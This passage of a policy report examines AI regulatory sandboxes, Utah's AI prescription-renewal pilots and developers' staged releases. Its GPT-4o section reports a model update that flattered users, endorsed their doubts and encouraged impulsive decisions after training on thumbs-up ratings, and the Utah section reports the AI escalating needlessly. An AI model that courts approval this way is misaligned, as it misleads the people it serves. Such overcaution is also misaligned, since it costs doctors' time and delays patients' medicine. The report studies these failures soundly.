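The Digital Omnibus also allows the EU's AI Office to run its own sandbox. It would cover most systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. This is probably the most relevant sandbox for the uses in this report, since a product like ChatGPT would seem to qualify. But the AI Office does not have to open it. Smaller companies would get priority, though few of them train general-purpose models.

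### Germany's pilot

Germany ran a simulation before opening a regulatory sandbox. The Bundesnetzagentur, a federal regulator whose work includes telecommunications and energy, began the seven-month project in May 2025 with the federal data protection commissioner and the digital ministry of the state of Hesse. The sandbox itself ran for about five months, with two companies developing medical devices taking part. The Bundesnetzagentur's final report, *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project*, came out in April 2026.

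The pilot included no technical testing. Both products were at an early stage, and neither company had test data that met the legal requirements. The participants mostly worked on how the AI Act overlaps with the EU's rules on medical devices and data protection. Each company received an exit report with recommendations and a roadmap.

The companies mainly wanted guidance from the regulators, and they wanted their information kept confidential. They also valued contacts across the authorities, which helped them find out who was responsible for what. Companies often hope for more help than a sandbox can offer. The authority can explain what it expects but cannot act as their lawyer.

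The organisers concluded from this experience that a company should bring a legal question that matters to others in its market and that it could not settle by consulting a lawyer. Its product should be developed enough to test but still open to change, and the authority should check before admission that suitable test data exist. Choosing when to admit a product is an example of the Collingridge dilemma. The German devices were still easy to change, but there was nothing to test. Waiting until a device is finished would make it easy to test but expensive to change. The organisers suggest admitting a company at more than one stage, perhaps first for a legal feasibility study and again for a technical check shortly before launch.

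The pilot has been called "interesting and fruitful in all its dimensions". This is plausible for the authorities, who learned to work together. But the pilot involved only two companies and no testing, so it can't show that sandboxes make devices safer or bring them to market faster. It also left open how a regulator that has seen one company's secrets should advise that company's competitors, and how lessons from a sandbox reach the people who write the laws.

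### What the UK's financial sandbox has shown

Financial regulators have run sandboxes the longest. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016 for companies with new financial products, and many other countries copied it. In its first two rounds, the Authority accepted 50 of 146 applications. It kept the tests small and required safeguards suited to each product. When companies tested automated financial advice, for example, qualified advisers checked what the software recommended.

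According to the Authority's own review of the first year, about 90% of the companies that had completed a test in the first round were moving towards a wider launch, and around a third had significantly changed their business model because of what they learned. The tests were therefore useful to the companies, but the high success rate may mean either that the Authority chose good products and improved them or that its tests were easy to pass.

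The main independent study, by Cornelli and colleagues, found that companies raised 15% more capital after entering the sandbox, compared with similar companies outside it, and that their chance of raising any capital rose by 50%. This is good evidence that the sandbox helped them find investors, but very little evidence about how it affected their customers. Investors may have liked the reduced legal uncertainty or taken admission as a sign of quality, and neither makes a product safe. An app that got people to borrow more than they could repay might attract investors because it was profitable.

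To show whether sandboxes affect consumer harm, a study would have to compare complaints, losses and refunds among customers of sandbox products with those among customers of similar products that never went through a sandbox. No well-known study appears to do this. When more suitable companies apply than a sandbox can hold, the regulator could choose among them by lottery, then compare complaints per 1,000 customers three years later between the companies it admitted and those it turned away. With a few dozen companies in each round, the regulator would probably need to combine several rounds, or several countries, to detect a difference unless it was large.

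There is also little evidence that sandboxes lead to better rules. Marcelin cites reports by the OECD and the World Bank that found benefits such as closer contact between regulators and new companies, but the World Bank also warned that paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh these benefits. Spain's guidelines show that a sandbox can produce advice quickly. To show that the sandbox improved the advice, someone would need to identify what the authority changed because of the 12 systems and check whether later products had fewer problems as a result.

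Even good results from finance might not carry over to AI. A company can usually repay money it loses for a customer, but it cannot undo a missed diagnosis or a year of dependence on a companion chatbot. A general-purpose model may also change several times during a trial, so the product at the end of the sandbox may differ from the one first admitted.

### Criticisms and replies

Months of close work with a company can make a regulator sympathetic to it, and officials who helped to plan a trial may not want to call it a failure. Economists call the extreme version *regulatory capture*, in which the regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. The EU's design adds to the risk by directing authorities to use their discretion to support innovation. The authority that ran the sandbox may also later police the product. The German organisers see this as an advantage because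 the authority will already understand the technology. They have a point, since a regulator that kept its distance from AI companies would know much less about AI. A reasonable compromise is to let the sandbox team share what it knows but have other officials decide on enforcement, and to publish the exit report so that outsiders can check the reasoning.

Customers may also take admission to a sandbox as a seal of approval. The Regulatory Review uses the phrase "façade of regulatory legitimacy" for this criticism of the UK's sandbox. The funding results are consistent with this concern, because if professional investors treat admission as a good sign, ordinary customers probably will too. A regulator can forbid companies to advertise their participation and make them tell every user that the product is on trial. Companies should name the missing protection in that notice, because "No doctor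 has checked this answer" is more useful to a patient than "this service is part of a regulatory sandbox".

Marcelin warns that companies may choose whichever country's sandbox is least strict. Choosing between countries is not always bad, because a company may want the authority that knows most about medical devices. It becomes a problem if an easy trial in one country helps a product enter all the others. Common standards would help, and Europe has started to develop them. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes principles that the European Commission proposed in September for all kinds of sandboxes. Member states agreed on common principles in early December, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). These principles are recommendations, so a country can still use a lenient sandbox to attract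 companies. So far, though, companies have had very few sandboxes to choose from.

The statistical objection is harder to answer. Suppose a sandbox trial has 500 users and none of them comes to serious harm. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. If the company then opened the product to a million people, up to 6,000 of them might be seriously harmed. Better supervision would not change this arithmetic, but the regulator can limit the size of the next step. If the company may expand only to 5,000 users, the same rate would harm about 30 people, and the larger group would show much more clearly whether the rate is that high. A small trial can therefore justify a somewhat larger one, but almost never a full launch. Small trials are also good for finding common problems, such as users misunderstanding the instructions, which may appear among the first 20 people.

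Finally, a temporary trial may have no clear end, which matters most for waivers. When a waiver expires, the company has to withdraw a service that people now rely on unless the legislature has changed the rule, so both the company and its users will press for an extension. The regulator may also want to extend a trial if its results are unclear, as the results of small trials often are. Europe's common principles call for an exit strategy and for procedures to stop experiments that fail or could cause harm. The regulator should settle these before the first user joins, including what happens to users if the service is withdrawn. In a trial of a therapy chatbot, for instance, the company might have to pay for a handover to a human therapist.

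### When a sandbox is the wrong tool

A sandbox is useful when a rule or its interpretation blocks a use, a limited trial could show what to do about it, and the regulator can stop the trial before it causes much harm. Many borderline uses fail at least one of these tests.

OpenAI could offer erotica to adults without a waiver, but nobody knew how many users would become dependent, and a six-month trial would have been a poor way to find out. A regulator's supervision would not have made up for the lack of consent in the persuasion experiment on Reddit. No testing plan could authorise a nudification app, because the EU's prohibitions still apply during real-world testing.

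Sometimes a simpler option than a sandbox would do. If a company only wants to know which legal category its product falls into, it should ask a lawyer or the regulator's helpdesk. If it wants to know how often its chatbot recommends the wrong dose, it can test that without involving patients. And if a rule serves no purpose, the legislature should repeal it, because exempting companies one at a time gives each an advantage over competitors that must still obey the rule.

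The regulator also needs enough staff to monitor each trial. An unmonitored trial exposes people to the same risks as an ordinary launch, but the regulator's involvement makes it look safer. An authority that can follow only two trials closely should accept only two, even if a dozen good applicants are waiting.

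## A sandbox trial in detail: AI prescriptions in Utah

Utah's sandbox works through *regulatory mitigation agreements*, contracts that each suspend named state rules for one company and one use. The agreement with Doctronic was the first for clinical care, and the state has published the contract, some results and many of the later changes.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's Division of Professional Licensing and Doctronic signed the agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025. The agreement was to last 12 months from signing, but according to TechTarget, the pilot launched in January 2026, more than two months into that term.

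### What the state waived

Prescribing drugs without a licence is normally illegal in Utah. Under the agreement, Doctronic's AI could authorise a renewal itself and send it to a pharmacist. As long as the company kept to the terms, the Division would not enforce:

- the rules against practising without a licence, for the AI's renewals
- parts of the telehealth law, including the duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient
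- the rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct, for a doctor whose only role is to be the named prescriber and who never deals with the patient

Laws on privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure stayed in force, and anyone harmed could still sue. The waiver did not cover Doctronic's other services, such as its symptom chatbot.

The exemption from keeping patient records is hard to justify. Doctronic had to log the AI's decisions anyway, and a patient's next doctor would want to know what the AI asked and what the patient answered.

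### From the request to the pharmacy

A renewal goes through six steps:

1. The patient creates a free account and proves their identity through an outside verification company.
2. The patient photographs the label or bottle. Software reads the name, drug and dose, and the process stops if they do not match the patient.
3. Doctronic checks the Surescripts prescription history. If it shows a newer prescription with a different dose, a Utah doctor takes over.
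4. The AI interviews the patient about the drug, their condition and their other medicines.
5. The AI either recommends renewal or escalates the case to a doctor.
6. The pharmacist receives a renewal marked as coming from an AI system, and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

Before the interview, the patient also has to acknowledge that they are dealing with AI and learn how Doctronic will use their data and how to complain to the state. They can ask for a doctor at any point.

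The identity and prescription checks are fairly strong because they rely on documents and outside records. The clinical check relies much more on the patient's own answers. Doctronic's proposal lists three triggers for escalation: a case that exceeds preset complexity thresholds, conflicting information, and signs of a complication from the drug. It does not give the thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell how bad a side effect must be before a doctor is alerted.

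The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the state's agreements ensure a company "gains nothing by escalating less". This seems too optimistic, because a company may save on doctors' time by escalating less. Medical Economics (2026) reported that Doctronic charged $4 for a renewal, which would cover only two minutes of a doctor's time if the doctor costs $120 an hour.

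### The drug list

The original list had 192 entries in nine classes, from heart drugs to vitamins. It had no controlled substances. It also left out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's May memo on health records, *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Before launch, outside doctors and pharmacists had persuaded the state to remove several riskier drugs.

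The exclusion of drugs that need monitoring was not strict. The list included metformin for diabetes and several statins for cholesterol, though the same memo lists kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins. It also included ketorolac, a strong painkiller. US labelling limits ketorolac tablets to five days of use, but the shortest renewal was 30 days. Ketorolac also comes as eye drops, but the list classed it as a pain drug and gave no doses or forms. The AI might well have refused to renew the tablets, but if the list had specified forms and maximum durations, preventing such a renewal would not have depended on the AI.

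### Reports, termination and extension

Every month, Doctronic had to report how many renewals the AI accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed with each kind of decision, any complaints, and any harm it knew of. It also had to include excerpts from a random sample of cases. A final report was due within 30 days of the end of the agreement.

If Doctronic broke its obligations, the state could demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and could cancel the agreement if the plan was inadequate. Either side could also end the agreement at any time, for any reason, which would end the waiver immediately.

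This gave the state plenty of power to stop the trial, but the agreement had no *stopping rule*, a condition set in advance for pausing or ending a trial. For example, it did not specify how many unsafe renewals would trigger a pause or an end. Without such a rule, officials have to decide whether a problem is serious enough while the company and its patients are pressing them to continue. The agreement also had no plan for telling patients that the service was closing. Someone with a 90-day supply might find out only when they tried to renew it.

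The agreement allowed one extension of up to 12 months, while Utah's FAQ says the state may grant two. The original term ended in late October 2026, and it is unclear whether the state extended it. If it did not, Doctronic's final report was due in late November.

### Three phases without a pass mark

The agreement reduced the doctors' role in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | Measures |
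|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | How often the AI approves a request, how often doctors agree, and how often the pharmacy receives the prescription |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and time taken |

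The agreement calls these measures "benchmarks" but sets no pass mark for any of them. Under its terms, Doctronic's progress to the next phase would not have depended on whether its *concordance rate* (the share of cases in which a human reviewer agrees with the AI) was 99% or 70%. The only planned review of clinical outcomes was an annual one in Phase 3, which could hardly take place within a 12-month trial that had to complete two other phases first.

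The state does not appear to have published a pass mark for Doctronic since. In April, the Utah Department of Commerce told the medical board that Doctronic had to demonstrate "consistent safety" before Phase 2, but it gave no number. The FAQ says a tool ordinarily has to reach a numeric agreement rate before it moves on, but for Doctronic it lists only a number of prescriptions and the Office's approval.

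The state could have set a minimum and still left room for judgement, as it did in later agreements. Judgement has some value here because a single number doesn't show whether a disagreement was about hay fever tablets or a blood thinner.

In early May 2026, doctors were still reviewing every renewal under Phase 1. It is unclear whether any part of the pilot has since moved to Phase 2.

### The first five months

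The state later released figures for the first five months. As Fierce Healthcare reports, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of these recommendations. When the first doctor asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors judged renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI had recommended it. The AI did not recommend renewal in the other 28% of cases, and doctors agreed with 69% of its clinical escalations.

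These percentages have different denominators, so they are easier to compare as cases per 100 requests. The table assumes that all 28 escalated cases were clinical and that a doctor judged each one.

| What happened | Calculation | Cases per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 72 × 0.91 | 65.5 |
| First doctor wanted more information, but the second found renewal appropriate | 72 × (0.97 − 0.91) | 4.3 |
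| Neither doctor found renewal appropriate on the information available | 72 × 0.03 | 2.2 |
| AI escalated and the doctor agreed | 28 × 0.69 | 19.3 |
| AI escalated and the doctor disagreed | 28 × 0.31 | 8.7 |

The AI and the first doctor therefore agreed in about 85 cases out of 100, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. If the doctors would have renewed the prescription whenever they disagreed with an escalation, they favoured renewal in about 74 cases. Two reviewers who picked 72 and 74 cases for renewal at random would agree in about 61. The AI did much better than that, but the high rate of chance agreement makes 85 less impressive.

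In the table, the AI was too cautious more often than it was too willing to renew. The State of Utah told the medical board that this overcaution "is good". It is probably good for safety, but each unnecessary escalation takes a doctor's time and may delay the patient's medicine.

The most worrying cases are the 2.2 in which neither doctor was satisfied. They make up 3% of the AI's recommendations, so if the AI acted alone and performed equally well, about 300 of every 10,000 renewals would be like these. A renewal that needs more information is not necessarily dangerous. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that the reported disagreements carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Doctronic supplied the analyses behind those risk ratings.

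### Why these figures are weak evidence

The doctors who reviewed the AI's decisions worked with Doctronic. The company could move to a phase with less review only if its doctors and its AI agreed often enough to satisfy the state. Even honest doctors could be unconsciously lenient in close cases. They also saw mainly information the AI had gathered.

The 97% figure has a further problem. Only disputed recommendations got a second reader, who could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. Suppose two doctors each approved 91% of cases at random, without reading them. The chance that at least one of them approved a given case would be

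1 − 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.992,

or 99.2%, which is higher than Doctronic's figure. The 97% therefore shows very little about how good the recommendations were.

A second doctor should also have read a random sample of the cases that the first doctor approved. If the second doctor had questioned just 5% of the 65.5 approved cases per 100 requests, there would have been 3.3 more doubtful renewals, on top of the 2.2 already known. According to the state's slides for the medical board, doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Two doctors would have to read the same ordinary cases independently to establish that, but the published second readings covered only disputed cases.

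The figures also do not measure benefits. Patients and pharmacists told the state they liked features such as round-the-clock availability and support for several languages, but these reports are anecdotal. Phase 1 was poorly suited to measuring the benefits of removing the doctor, because a doctor still had to approve every renewal.

The evidence from before the launch was not much better. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which its AI and the clinicians agreed on the top diagnosis in 81% of cases and on the treatment plan in 99.2%. Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the study. Diagnosing a new complaint is also a different task from deciding whether a long-term drug is still safe. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, an analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* found meaningful guardrails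 in the pilot but limited evidence from before it began.

### What a clean record would rule out

If 250 independent cases pass without a serious harm, the rule of three puts the rate of serious harm below about 1.2% with 95% confidence. For 1,250 cases, the limit is about 0.24%. If the AI later handled 100,000 renewals a year, a rate of 0.24% would mean 240 serious harms a year. Completing the first two phases without an incident would therefore be encouraging, but would not show that the AI was safe enough to use on a large scale.

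A clean record in Phase 1 would show even less about the AI on its own, because doctors could stop its mistakes. The number of unsafe renewals the AI recommended, including any that doctors stopped, is more relevant.

The state later changed how the pilot advances. According to the FAQ, each group of medications now moves to Phase 2 separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the Office approves. Medical Economics reported in January that the company already described its reviews this way. If the groups are the nine classes on the drug list, doctors would review at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group reached Phase 2.

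This is a clear improvement, because 250 vitamin renewals would no longer count as evidence about heart drugs. But the groups are still broad. For example, the group of drugs that prevent blood clots includes both aspirin and rivaroxaban, a much stronger blood thinner. If only 25 of the group's 250 prescriptions were for rivaroxaban, finding no harm would rule out only harm rates above about 12% for that drug.

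The rule also counts prescriptions, whereas the original agreement counted patients. If the average patient renewed 2.5 drugs, 250 prescriptions would come from only 100 people. Results for the same patient's prescriptions would not be independent, since a patient who forgets to mention kidney disease will probably forget it for every drug.

Phase 3 could also miss rare errors because doctors read only a sample of the renewals. Suppose the AI issues 10,000 renewals a month and 10 of them are unsafe. A random 5% sample has only about a 40% chance of including any of the 10, and a 10% sample has about a 65% chance. Doctors could find more unsafe renewals by reading every renewal of the riskiest drugs and a smaller share of the rest.

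### What changed during the pilot

The medical board's objection in April prompted the state to look again at the pilot, and officials proposed or made several changes:

- **Drugs removed:** The state took flecainide, which controls heart rhythm, off the list. It also removed butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills that can be habit-forming.
- **Blood thinners:** In the May memo, the Office proposed asking about bleeding before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel. Any warning sign would send the case to a doctor. The first renewal would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a doctor at about day 90 and twice a year after that.
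- **Steroids:** The AI would never renew a short course by itself. Patients on long-term prednisone would see a doctor at day 60 and then every three months.
- **Chlorthalidone:** Patients taking this blood pressure drug would need a recent blood test and a doctor's visit at day 90.
- **Independent checks:** The state began a third-party evaluation of the pilot.

The state's slides mention a "clarification of process on certain drugs", but it is unclear whether all the proposed limits took effect. An outside red-teaming report found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, though the Office thought the existing safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

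These changes suggest that the trial was finding problems. But most of the drug rules came from doctors and pharmacists who knew the drugs' risks, and didn't depend on the pilot's results, so the state could have adopted them before the first renewal.

### Who pays when a renewal harms someone

The agreement kept patients' right to sue, but Doctronic tried to limit it in its terms of service. In the May memo, the Office objected to a clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also disclaimed any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of the patient's fees, whichever was greater. The cap would nearly always be $200, because each renewal cost $4.

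A court might have refused to enforce these terms, but they could have discouraged injured patients from bringing a claim. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for AI renewals. The state later told the medical board that Doctronic's terms had changed to clarify liability.

The FAQ now lists three protections for patients. A licensed doctor is the prescriber of record for every prescription, companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and they must have insurance that covers the AI or insure themselves. Self-insurance by a young company is weak protection, because the company may be unable to pay a patient who wins a large claim.

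The named doctor is also less accountable than the FAQ suggests when it describes the licensing standards for responsible professionals as "untouched". In the original Doctronic agreement, the Division promised not to enforce its conduct rules against doctors whose only role was to be the named prescriber for a renewal. A patient could still try to sue such a doctor.

In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law professor Michelle Mello explains that courts have not settled how to divide blame between the doctor, the company and perhaps the maker of an underlying model, mostly because nobody has brought them such a case. She considers most of the drugs low risk but warns that approval of one narrow use can quickly lead to much wider ones. Doctronic has what it calls a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy, and was in talks to expand to Arizona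 and Wyoming.

### The federal position

Utah can waive only its own rules. Federal law generally requires a licensed practitioner's prescription for these drugs, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), neither state nor federal law technically allows an AI program to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

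This lets the pilots continue, but the FDA has not approved the system or certified that it is safe, and the agency's leaders could change their minds. Putting a doctor's name on each prescription may help satisfy the federal requirement, though that argument is weaker if the doctor never sees the case. *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, an analysis by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, also treats the federal position and malpractice liability as unsettled.

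The agreement leaves this risk with Doctronic, which must obtain any federal permission it needs. The FDA's silence is a poor basis for long-term investment by a company planning to expand. Patients also have reason to want a clear answer, because they may assume that a federal agency has checked the system.

### How Nolla's agreement differs

In October 2026, Utah added three pilots, covering acne, refills and pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Nolla Health's acne pilot goes further than Doctronic's because the AI diagnoses patients and starts new treatments.

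The table compares the original Doctronic contract with the agreement between Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Nolla and the licensing division, and with the rules for Nolla in the state's FAQ.

| Clause | Doctronic, October 2025 | Nolla, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's task | Renew existing prescriptions | Diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams or gels |
| Start of the 12 months | When the parties sign | When customers can use the product |
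| Review before issue | One doctor | Two independent doctors |
| Pass mark for less review | None | At least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" |
| Final stage | Doctors review 5–10% a month | Doctors review at least 10% a month, plus every reported harm or disagreement |
| Serious incidents | Company reports them, with no set deadline | Company reports them within 24 hours, and doctors go back to reviewing every case |
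| Terms of service | No rule | No disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm, and the state reviews the terms before launch |
| Publicity | Only with the state's written approval | Factual statements allowed, but no suggestion of endorsement |
| Advertising | No commercial use of patients' data | Advertisements allowed if clearly labelled |

The state evidently learned from Doctronic's pilot. Nolla's 12 months do not run out while it is still preparing, its patients do not depend on a later correction to the terms of service, and the rule on serious incidents is a real stopping rule. Nolla also has hard stops, which are conditions that must end the AI's part in a case, including severe acne, pregnancy and being under 18. The requirement that the AI miss none of these is useful because a high average agreement rate could hide a few dangerous errors.

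Some clauses did not become stricter. Nolla can show its users labelled advertisements, which could steer a patient towards a product they do not need. It can also publicise its part in the sandbox, which patients may mistake for an endorsement.

Acne is a sensible choice for a first trial of new prescriptions. The AI can prescribe only low-risk skin treatments, such as azelaic acid, and cannot prescribe pills or isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects. The worst likely result is irritated skin or a delay in recognising another condition. But a successful trial would show little about whether AI could safely start treatment for high blood pressure, where a mistake may cause no symptoms until it does serious damage.

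### Legion and August

Legion Health's pilot, which the state approved earlier in 2026, covers refills for patients who are stable on psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce excludes antipsychotics, benzodiazepines and all controlled substances from the pilot. A patient who shows signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects is sent to a clinician immediately.

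Legion has the strictest published pass marks. A doctor reviews each of the first 250 requests before it goes to the pharmacy, and Legion passes only if the doctor agrees with the AI's decision on more than 98% of them, which allows at most four disagreements. Doctors review the next 1,000 requests after they go to the pharmacy, and agreement must exceed 99%, which allows at most nine disagreements.

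Doctronic's results so far would have failed Legion's first pass mark, whether the state used the 91% of recommended renewals that the first doctor agreed with or the more generous figure of 97%. They would have failed Nolla's 95% mark on the first figure but passed on the second. A pass mark is therefore of limited use unless the agreement also specifies which cases count and whether a second doctor can overturn a disagreement.

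Doctronic's list also includes common antidepressants such as sertraline and fluoxetine, so a patient could ask either company to renew the same drug. It is odd, then, that only Legion has a public pass mark. The state could fix this by setting one standard for each type of drug, whichever company renews it.

A very high mark can also give a company a reason to choose lenient reviewers. If doctors agree with one another in only 95% of cases, even an excellent AI will struggle to reach 98% unless its reviewers defer to it. Using independent doctors who judge each case before seeing the AI's answer would reduce this problem.

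August AI's refill pilot was one of three pilots added in October. According to the FAQ, it has the same basic structure as Doctronic's. At first, a doctor reviews every refill, and once the company meets its benchmarks, the AI may send refills directly to pharmacies. The approved lists for the three refill pilots range from about 20 to about 200 drugs.

Doctronic appears to be the only one of these companies with published results. It is unsurprising that Nolla and August have none, since by early December they had had at most two months to produce them. Legion has had longer, and its results would be especially useful because they could be judged against a clear standard.

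### A draft law before the autonomous phases

The state is already preparing permanent rules. On 24 November, the Office and a state representative posted draft language for the 2027 legislative session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes three classes of clinical AI:

- An **assistive** system drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, but a licensed provider decides.
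- A **directive** system follows a written protocol approved in advance, and a provider reviews the case only after it has acted.
- An **integrated autonomous** system can make a diagnosis, prescribe a drug or treat a patient with no meaningful review at all.

Under the draft, a review counts as meaningful only if a licensed provider checks what the AI produced for that patient before the patient receives it. Doctronic's Phase 1 would meet this definition if the doctors actually examined each case. Phases 2 and 3 would not, because reading a case afterwards, or reading only one case in 20, cannot protect a patient who already has the drug. The draft would also hold the company responsible as a provider and give it no protection from malpractice claims, which would settle some questions that the pilots left to contracts.

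Drafting the law now has advantages, since liability rules do not need to wait for trial data and the Office describes the text as "not set in stone". But the state has published no results from a phase in which the AI renewed prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval. *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, thinks the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that its tools work, not policy. The legislature could pass the liability rules in 2027 and delay permission for autonomous prescribing until independent reviewers have published results from Phase 2.

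## Staged release by AI developers

Staged release lets a developer limit harm without a regulator's help. The steps resemble the phases of Utah's pilot, but the main weakness is that the company usually sets them itself and can change them.

### What a developer can stage

| What changes between steps | A cautious step | Can the developer take a wider step back? |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Only vetted hospitals can use a medical model | Yes, by closing accounts |
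| Which functions work | The model describes photographs but does not identify faces | Yes, by switching a function off |
| How many requests users can make | Fifty a day for each account | Yes, by lowering the limit |
| How much the AI does alone | It drafts an email, and the user sends it | It can withdraw the permission, but not the emails the AI has sent |
| Whether anyone can download the weights | The company runs the model on its own servers | No |

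A limited release of a model's weights (its trained parameters) can become a full one, because anyone with a copy can pass it on. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online.

Other steps can be hard to reverse in practice. OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying customers within days because so many users objected. A developer that may need to withdraw something should tell users at the start.

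The number of users is also a poor guide to how cautious a release stage is. A hundred people whose AI can move money out of their bank accounts may be at more risk than 10,000 whose AI only gives advice about saving.

### GPT-2 and Voice Engine

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online or produce spam. It therefore published the smallest of four versions in February, larger ones in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI could not take back a version once it was published, but starting with the weakest reduced the risk at each step.

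In November, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. Its partners at Cornell University had found that people rated text from the largest version only slightly more credible than text from the next largest (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10). This was a good reason to release the largest version, because the next largest was already public and carried most of the same risk.

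No one can say whether the delay prevented any harm. The fears may have been exaggerated, or the delay may have given people time to prepare. OpenAI controlled the timing for only about six months. In August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the largest version, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

In March 2024, OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, a tool that imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording. Only a small group of partners could use it, including one that helped patients who were losing their speech. The partners had to get the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI said the results would help it decide whether and how to release the tool more widely.

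A year later, Voice Engine was still in preview. OpenAI used the technology for the preset voices in its products, and later let some business customers create custom voices if they supplied a recording of the speaker's consent. Meanwhile, other companies sold voice cloning to the public, so fraudsters who couldn't use OpenAI's tool could easily use another. OpenAI published no end date or criteria for the preview, so outsiders couldn't tell what evidence would have led it to release the tool or abandon it.

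### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and within days withdrew the update because it flattered users. It also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the launch:

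| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests, which use prepared questions | Generally good | None of the tests used for launch decisions measured sycophancy |
| A trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version | Users can like a reply that is bad for them |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off | They had only an impression, and the other results were good |

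OpenAI had safety tests that could block a launch, but they mostly covered misuse by malicious users. It used its tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress. The company therefore had to decide whether a few experts' unease outweighed good quantitative results, and it decided that it did not.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

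OpenAI misjudged the update because it relied on users' approval. The update added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more agreeable. The user trial then used similar measures, including thumbs-up ratings and which of two replies people preferred. A model trained to win approval was likely to do well in a trial that measured approval, whether or not it was good for people.

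Harm can even appear as a success in such a trial. If the new version encouraged 1% of users to do something reckless, such as stopping their medication, and those users enjoyed the encouragement, the trial would show only an improvement.

OpenAI's first explanation, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It then announced several changes:

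- It would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only testers' impressions and the user trial looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to its checks before launch.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model first and give direct feedback.
- It would announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

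The first change is the most important, because the testers had noticed the problem but lacked the authority to stop the launch. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 suggests that a model's behaviour can now block its launch.

A slower rollout would probably have helped. OpenAI spotted the problem from real use within about three days, so pausing at 10% of users for a week would have exposed about a tenth as many people. A longer trial would not have helped much if the company had kept measuring approval.

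### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. This ability can help defenders fix flaws but also help attackers exploit them, so Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders instead of releasing it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders "a head start" and names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the partners.

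The software developer Simon Willison supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and he expected similar abilities to spread soon. A head start helps defenders only if they can act on it in time. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, by a journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, asked whether they could.

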